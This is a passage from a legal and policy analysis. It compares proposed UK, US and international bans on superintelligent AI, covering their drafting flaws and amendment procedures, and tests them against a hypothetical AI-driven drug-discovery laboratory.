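An open-ended "could lead to" would therefore probably fail in a criminal case, but a court could still uphold the rest of the bill by limiting the definition to the six listed traits. The Supreme Court did much the same in *Skilling v. United States* (2010), when it limited a vague fraud law to bribes and kickbacks. Congress could avoid the problem by stating that the list is complete, but then an unforeseen dangerous trait would stay legal until Congress added it.

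British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. They can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires criminal law to be reasonably foreseeable.

### Changing the limits without new legislation

A legislature can keep a list precise and let someone else update it. The UK draft gives this power to the Home Secretary. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives it to an international agency with a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and all the parties to the treaty would elect the other ten.

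| Change | Who starts it | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| New precursor resource (UK draft) | Home Secretary | None, unless either House objects |
| New precursor skill (UK draft) | Home Secretary | Both Houses must vote for it |
| New precursor accelerant (UK draft) | Home Secretary | Unclear because of a drafting error |
| New training limit (treaty) | Director-General | Majority of council members voting |
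| Exception for a particular use (treaty) | The agency | Two-thirds of the council |

The British procedures differ more than they seem to. A regulation that needs no vote stays in force unless either House rejects it, usually within 40 days. The Commons last rejected one this way in 1979.

If a Home Secretary added "writing software" to the precursor skills by regulation, anyone in Britain who set out to make an AI system better at programming would risk life imprisonment from the day the regulation took effect, even though the definition of superintelligence had not changed. A court could strike down the regulation if nobody could reasonably regard programming ability as a sign of approaching superintelligence, but plenty of experts would say it is one.

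The Home Secretary would have much less power to make more AI legal. The draft requires the four original skills to stay on the list and gives no power to license a useful project. Regulations under section 13 could set a generous threshold for what counts as a material improvement, but a court would not have to follow it.

Section 29 would also let the Home Secretary stop work on a system without changing any list. If a precursor skill is approaching a level that threatens national security, the Home Secretary could order the developer to stop using the system for up to six months, even if nobody has broken the law. The Home Secretary could renew the order repeatedly, after reviewing it and explaining the reasons to Parliament each time.

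The treaty's limits can be loosened or tightened more easily. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attended, six votes could change the training limit for every country. An exception for a single medical project would need ten votes, if two-thirds means two-thirds of the full council. In an emergency, the Director-General can change a limit alone for thirty days, but only where inaction would be a security risk, so the Director-General would normally use this power to tighten the rules. Under the MIRI draft agreement of November 2025, by contrast, the United States and China can each block a change. That would protect permitted AI from a sudden restriction but also let either country keep an outdated limit in place.

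A decision by an international agency might not bind companies straight away. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled on exemptions from the international ban on methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The countries in the Montreal Protocol had agreed on conditions for the exemptions after the United States joined, and the court held that American judges could not enforce those later decisions as law. Unless Congress provided otherwise, a lower training limit set by the agency might therefore bind the US government internationally while an American company could still legally exceed it.

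### Faulty cross-references in the UK draft

A numbering mistake in ControlAI's published draft makes it unclear whether Parliament must approve new precursor accelerants. Section 6(5) requires both Houses to approve "regulations under subsection (5)", but the power to add accelerants is in subsection (4), and subsection (5) gives no power to make regulations. Read literally, the draft would leave new accelerants to the default rule in section 39, and a Home Secretary could add a new kind of forbidden research without a vote.

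One misplaced line seems to have caused all the errors in section 6. The duty to specify automated AI research appears as paragraph (c) of the first subsection, although it is not part of the definition there. If it were a separate subsection (2), like the equivalent duties in sections 4 and 5, each later subsection's number would go up by one. Every cross-reference in the section would be correct, including the one that is now wrong in the definition of material autonomy.

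Section 20 contains a different mistake. It sets the fine for breaking the prescribed precautions but refers to an offence under section 13(7), which only specifies when the Home Secretary is to review an assessment. The offence is in section 13(9). Read literally, the draft makes it a crime to ignore the precautions but provides no penalty.

The protection for whistle-blowers may be faulty too. Section 24 grants immunity from prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement. The main offences are in Parts 2 and 3, so an engineer who reported an illegal project might still face prosecution for working on it. The slips in sections 18, 25 and 34 are less serious. Section 34, for instance, refers to section 36 for a definition that is in section 35.

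It is unclear whether the version Sobel introduced in September corrected any of these errors, because no official print appears to be available. Parliament often does not print a backbench bill until shortly before its second reading. The wording Pinsent Masons quoted came from section 3, which has no such errors.

Judges can correct an obvious drafting mistake if they are sure what Parliament meant. But in *Inco Europe v First Choice Distribution* (2000), Lord Nicholls warned that they may have to refrain from doing so when a statute imposes punishment. A defendant facing life imprisonment for a kind of research newly added to the ban would cite that warning.

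### Broad or precise wording

Developers will exploit precise wording, as American gun makers did. A 1994 law banned semi-automatic rifles that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five listed features, such as a bayonet mount or a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed one or two features and kept selling otherwise identical rifles. An AI company could get around a list of forbidden abilities in the same way, by training a model to fail one test while keeping most of its usefulness.

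*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, which criticises harm-based definitions, predicts that companies would treat fines as a business cost, and argues that a ban they avoided 80% of the time would be a failure. It still recommends precise limits on abilities such as autonomous replication, together with strict liability, which would make intent irrelevant. It notes that US export law already penalises supplying restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended.

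Strict liability is reasonable if a developer can find out where the limit is. With wording as broad as the UK draft's, it would punish developers for exceeding a limit they could not have identified. The vaguer the description of the forbidden system, the more a fair law has to require proof of what the developer knew. The UK draft combines broad descriptions with a weak form of recklessness and a presumption in the prosecution's favour, so it gives developers little protection.

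The case against broad wording is that it deters lawful work. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, published a statement on the US bill nearly three weeks before the bill was introduced. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" and said that better AI could speed up medical research and reduce families' costs. But this objection would apply just as much to a perfectly worded ban.

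Better evidence comes from a law Congress passed in March 2018 against running websites with intent to "promote or facilitate" prostitution, with heavier penalties for reckless disregard of sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States, including the lawful ones, saying it could not risk its other services. The UK draft also combines "facilitate" with "reckless disregard", and its penalties are higher. A company with a worldwide turnover of £5 billion could be fined £500 million, and its directors could go to prison. If its lawyers put the chance of conviction at only 1%, the expected fine would be £5 million, more than many narrow tools would ever earn.

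Britain has detailed tax rules, and since 2013 a general rule has also let the authorities cancel the benefit of an abusive scheme that complies with them. A superintelligence ban could adopt a similar compromise, reserving prison for clearly defined conduct and using a broad civil power to stop projects that evade the definition. The suspension notices in section 26 of the UK draft could serve this purpose if they did not depend on a breach of the same broadly worded offences.

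British companies can also ask the tax authority to clear some transactions in advance. The UK draft has no equivalent, so the company with the translation program could not get a binding answer before it started training.

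## A drug-discovery system tested against the whole texts

A company that builds AI to find medicines has to comply with every clause of a law at once. Campaigners behind all five texts want to keep medical AI, but the most ambitious new drug-discovery systems combine several things the texts restrict, including general language models and long periods of unsupervised work.

### AI-directed laboratories

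OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how they used it to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the extracted contents of bacteria instead of living cells. Each round had three steps:

1. GPT-5 designed mixtures of ingredients, and a checking program made sure that the robots could prepare them.
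2. The robots made each mixture four times, in plates with 384 tiny wells, and measured how much protein it produced.
3. Software returned the results to GPT-5 as a data file, and GPT-5 used them to design the next round.

After six rounds and 29,527 mixtures, the best one made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. OpenAI puts the count at more than 36,000. Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory set the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

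Besides loading the machines, people corrected solutions that the robots dispensed unevenly and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round they gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and the Stanford paper, and switched to better DNA and cell extract. Results then improved sharply, but the study can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The test protein was a fluorescent marker rather than a medicine.

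Other systems are closer to drug discovery. Anthropic gave its Claude models up to 48 hours to design binders, which are proteins that attach to a target such as a molecule involved in disease. Claude chose where on the target each binder should attach and scored its designs with models that predict protein structure. Two outside companies then made and tested the 1,320 designs, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). *Latent-Y* (2026) describes an agent that designs small antibodies from a typed request. Laboratory tests confirmed working designs for six of its nine targets. Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* reports that GPT-5.4 and the company's own AI chose a chemistry research problem and ran the experiments in the company's laboratory.

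Google has tried to connect design and testing in a single loop. A Chinese news report, 张 (2026), *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, describes a test in which Google's agent found a molecule that seemed better until control experiments showed that it did not recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google's scientists still review the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robots. Such complete loops are rare, and Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, called them "still often anecdotal".

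### The example and its assumptions

The system tested here combines these parts and adds one. Its language model proposes protein drugs, uses a protein model to refine them, directs robots that make and test them, and then retrains the protein model on the results.

| Feature | Assumption | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 5 × 10^25 FLOP; equals experts in many fields, beats them in a few, and writes software well | Invented, but between outside estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 |
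| Protein model | 1 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, so 6 × 10^21 FLOP | Invented |
| Experiments | Robots make and test 1,000 new proteins a week | Ginkgo's robots averaged about 1,100 mixtures a week |
| Human approval | A scientist approves the target and budget every 168 hours | Claude worked for up to 48 hours, on design only |
| Retraining | Once a week the language model retrains the protein model, choosing the data and settings | Invented; GPT-5 received its results as a data file |

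The weekly retraining updates the protein model but not the language model, and it takes very little compute. If each protein has 250 amino acids and the protein model trains on each one 40 times, it processes 10 million tokens a week. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 10^16 FLOP, which one chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in two and a half minutes.

Both developers train their models after the law takes effect, and officials have granted no exceptions. A system that needs a licence counts as "permitted" if the law sets a standard that a developer could realistically meet. "Unclear" means the result depends on disputed wording, an official's discretion, or a standard that perhaps nobody could meet.

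### The verdict under each text

The UK draft bans the example system because of its two and a half minutes of retraining. The language model decides how to train the protein model without a person approving the plan beforehand, so the work counts as automated AI research. The laboratory experiments may also count, because section 6 includes acquiring data "for the purpose of improving AI systems", and every experiment supplies data for the protein model.

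ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to list automated AI research as a whole, so a court would probably not consider protein models separately, even if the company objected that a better one brings nobody closer to superintelligence. The words "to a substantial extent" seem to concern how much of the research the AI carries out, which here is nearly all of it, so the company would probably also fail if it argued that the research used too little computing to qualify.

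The US bill would ban the language model, because a model this good at programming probably has the trait related to AI research that the bill forbids. The model's training also exceeded the threshold for the pause. The main definition of superintelligence matters less, because Cappelletti reports that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and this model only equals experts in most of the fields it knows. The company would risk more than a fine, because Sanders and Casar proposed a "corporate death penalty" in their September summary, which presumably means forcing a company to dissolve.

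The MIRI draft agreement also bans the language model, because its training took 50 times the limit in Article IV. It allows everything specific to medicine. The protein model's training run is too small to require reporting, so the company would not have to show inspectors its data. The agreement also allows the retraining that the UK draft forbids, since Article VIII encourages drug-discovery research. The technical body could allow an exception for "medical technology", but the company would have to explain why the language model can also write software.

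The Aguirre proposal would class the system as autonomous, general and intelligent, which puts it in tier RT-3. Its total training compute is about a twentieth of the cap. Aguirre expects Tool AI to "revolutionize medicine" under human control, but this system works alone for a week at a time. Nobody knows whether a developer could produce the safety case that RT-3 requires for a large language model, so it is unclear whether the proposal would permit the system.

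The ControlAI plan bans the example too, because both models are found systems and the language model improves the protein model every week.

| Text | Clause that decides the case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| UK draft | Sections 6 and 14, on automated AI research | Banned |
| US bill | Precursor trait on AI research | Banned |
| MIRI draft agreement | Article IV, on training compute | Banned |
| Aguirre proposal | Tier RT-3, for systems with all three properties | Unclear |
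| ControlAI plan | Rule against AI improving AI | Banned |

### Changing one feature at a time

Each row after the first changes one feature of the example. The smaller language model took 5 × 10^23 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the original figure, and falls short of experts in most fields. In the last row, scientists use the protein model, run the experiments and do any retraining themselves.

| Version | UK draft | US bill | MIRI draft | Aguirre proposal | ControlAI plan |
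|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full example | Banned | Banned | Banned | Unclear | Banned |
| Smaller language model | Banned | Unclear | Unclear | Permitted | Banned |
| Approval of every experiment | Banned | Banned | Banned | Unclear | Banned |
| No retraining | Unclear | Banned | Banned | Unclear | Unclear |
| Protein model alone | Permitted | Unclear | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

With a smaller language model, the system would no longer be strongly intelligent under the Aguirre proposal, so it would fall to tier RT-2, which requires a more ordinary safety case. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to approve the training run, and Scher and colleagues set no standard for that decision beyond a list of approved techniques. The American pause would not apply, and the model might be too weak to greatly speed up AI research. But the whole system would still automate the retraining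 of one AI model, and it might "uplift" the design of biological weapons.

**Approval of every experiment.** A hospital or a voter would probably think of this safeguard first, but it doesn't change the result under any of the proposals. Under the UK draft, approving the experiments isn't enough, because the language model would still decide how to retrain the protein model. The American traits and the MIRI limit apply however closely people supervise the work. Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone could easily make autonomous, and the company could remove the approval step by changing a few lines of code.

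Leaving out retraining removes the offence that was easiest to prove under the UK draft. But the system may still have the precursor skill of developing high-risk technology, because it can design and make proteins for a week without direction, and some proteins are toxins. The company may also have materially improved that skill by connecting the language model to the robots.

The other doubt is whether an agent can improve itself without retraining. In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers had an agent write down useful lessons from a laboratory task. They then repeated the task, in some cases letting the agent read its earlier notes. The experiments used only dyes and water, but a drug company could use the same method. This would not change any model's parameters, yet section 6 of the UK draft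 also covers work on "self-correction mechanisms" for AI.

The ControlAI plan has a similar gap. Without retraining, the language model no longer improves another model, but it must still satisfy the rule against unbounded AI. The plan does not make clear how strong a case the developer of a general model would need.

Four of the texts permit the protein model on its own. The US bill is unclear, because its weapons trait might cover a model that could help someone design a toxin. The verdict under the MIRI text would change if the company needed a protein model as large as ESM3.

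### The smallest lawful change and its medical cost

The MIRI draft would require the least disruptive change. The company could replace its language model with one trained before the agreement took effect, because the draft lets people keep using existing models. It could also train that model further on chemistry, using up to 10^23 FLOP. Patients would lose nothing at first, since every language model in the studies above already exists. They would lose more each year as the company went without the better models that developers would otherwise have trained.

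Section 6 of the UK draft would require a scientist to approve the data and method before each weekly retraining. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes software that let an agent choose measurements within limits set by people, but required authorisation for operations that changed the state of the equipment. A similar lock on retraining could help a drug company enforce the approval rule. If a scientist spent an hour a week reading the plan, the system would lose less than 1% of its working time.

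The company would also need to deal with the precursor skill. It could test each retrained protein model for improved toxin design, discard any version that had improved materially, and stop the robots from making suspicious sequences. These steps would leave some legal doubt, but they would give the company a good defense against a charge of recklessness. They might also rule out some medicines. Ziconotide, a drug for severe pain, is a synthetic copy of a sea snail toxin, and a cautious filter could reject a similar drug.

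A British company could instead pay a foreign laboratory to run the whole project, since the draft does not cover work done wholly abroad. The company would have to leave the technical decisions to that laboratory, because section 38 covers projects with a "substantial part" of their technical or organisational steps in the UK. British laboratories would lose the work, though patients in the UK could still benefit from the medicine.

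Switching to the smaller language model would satisfy the Aguirre proposal if the company could also get the lower-tier safety case approved. A weaker model would probably choose worse experiments. In a simulation that replayed earlier chemistry results, Aspuru-Guzik's agent measured the best option at about its seventh attempt, while a random order would have taken 14.5 attempts on average, only about twice as many. Drug design has far more possibilities to search, so poor choices could waste many more measurements there.

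The ControlAI plan would require the company to give up more. People would have to take over the retraining, and the company would have to show convincingly what its language model could do. There is no agreed way to do that for a large general model, so the only safe choice would be to remove the language model and let scientists work with the protein model directly.

They would lose a lot of speed. *Latent-Y* reports that its agent made design campaigns 56 times faster, so a design job that took the agent one working day would take an expert about 11 weeks. The comparison relies on experts' estimates of their own time, which may be too high, and it leaves out laboratory work, which would be necessary either way. Delley and colleagues report that between 60% and more than 80% of the binders that computers rank highest typically fail in laboratory tests, so scientists might have to test 25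 to 50 or more to get ten that work.

Patients would lose the most under the US bill, because removing the language model might not be enough to comply. The company would also need a protein model that could not help anyone design a weapon. A model that could only adjust the binding region of existing antibodies might qualify. It could still improve some treatments for cancer and immune diseases, but it could not design new enzymes or small binders like those Claude produced. An American company also could not avoid the ban by paying a foreign laboratory to use the full system, since the bill reportedly prohibits funding such systems as well as possessing them.
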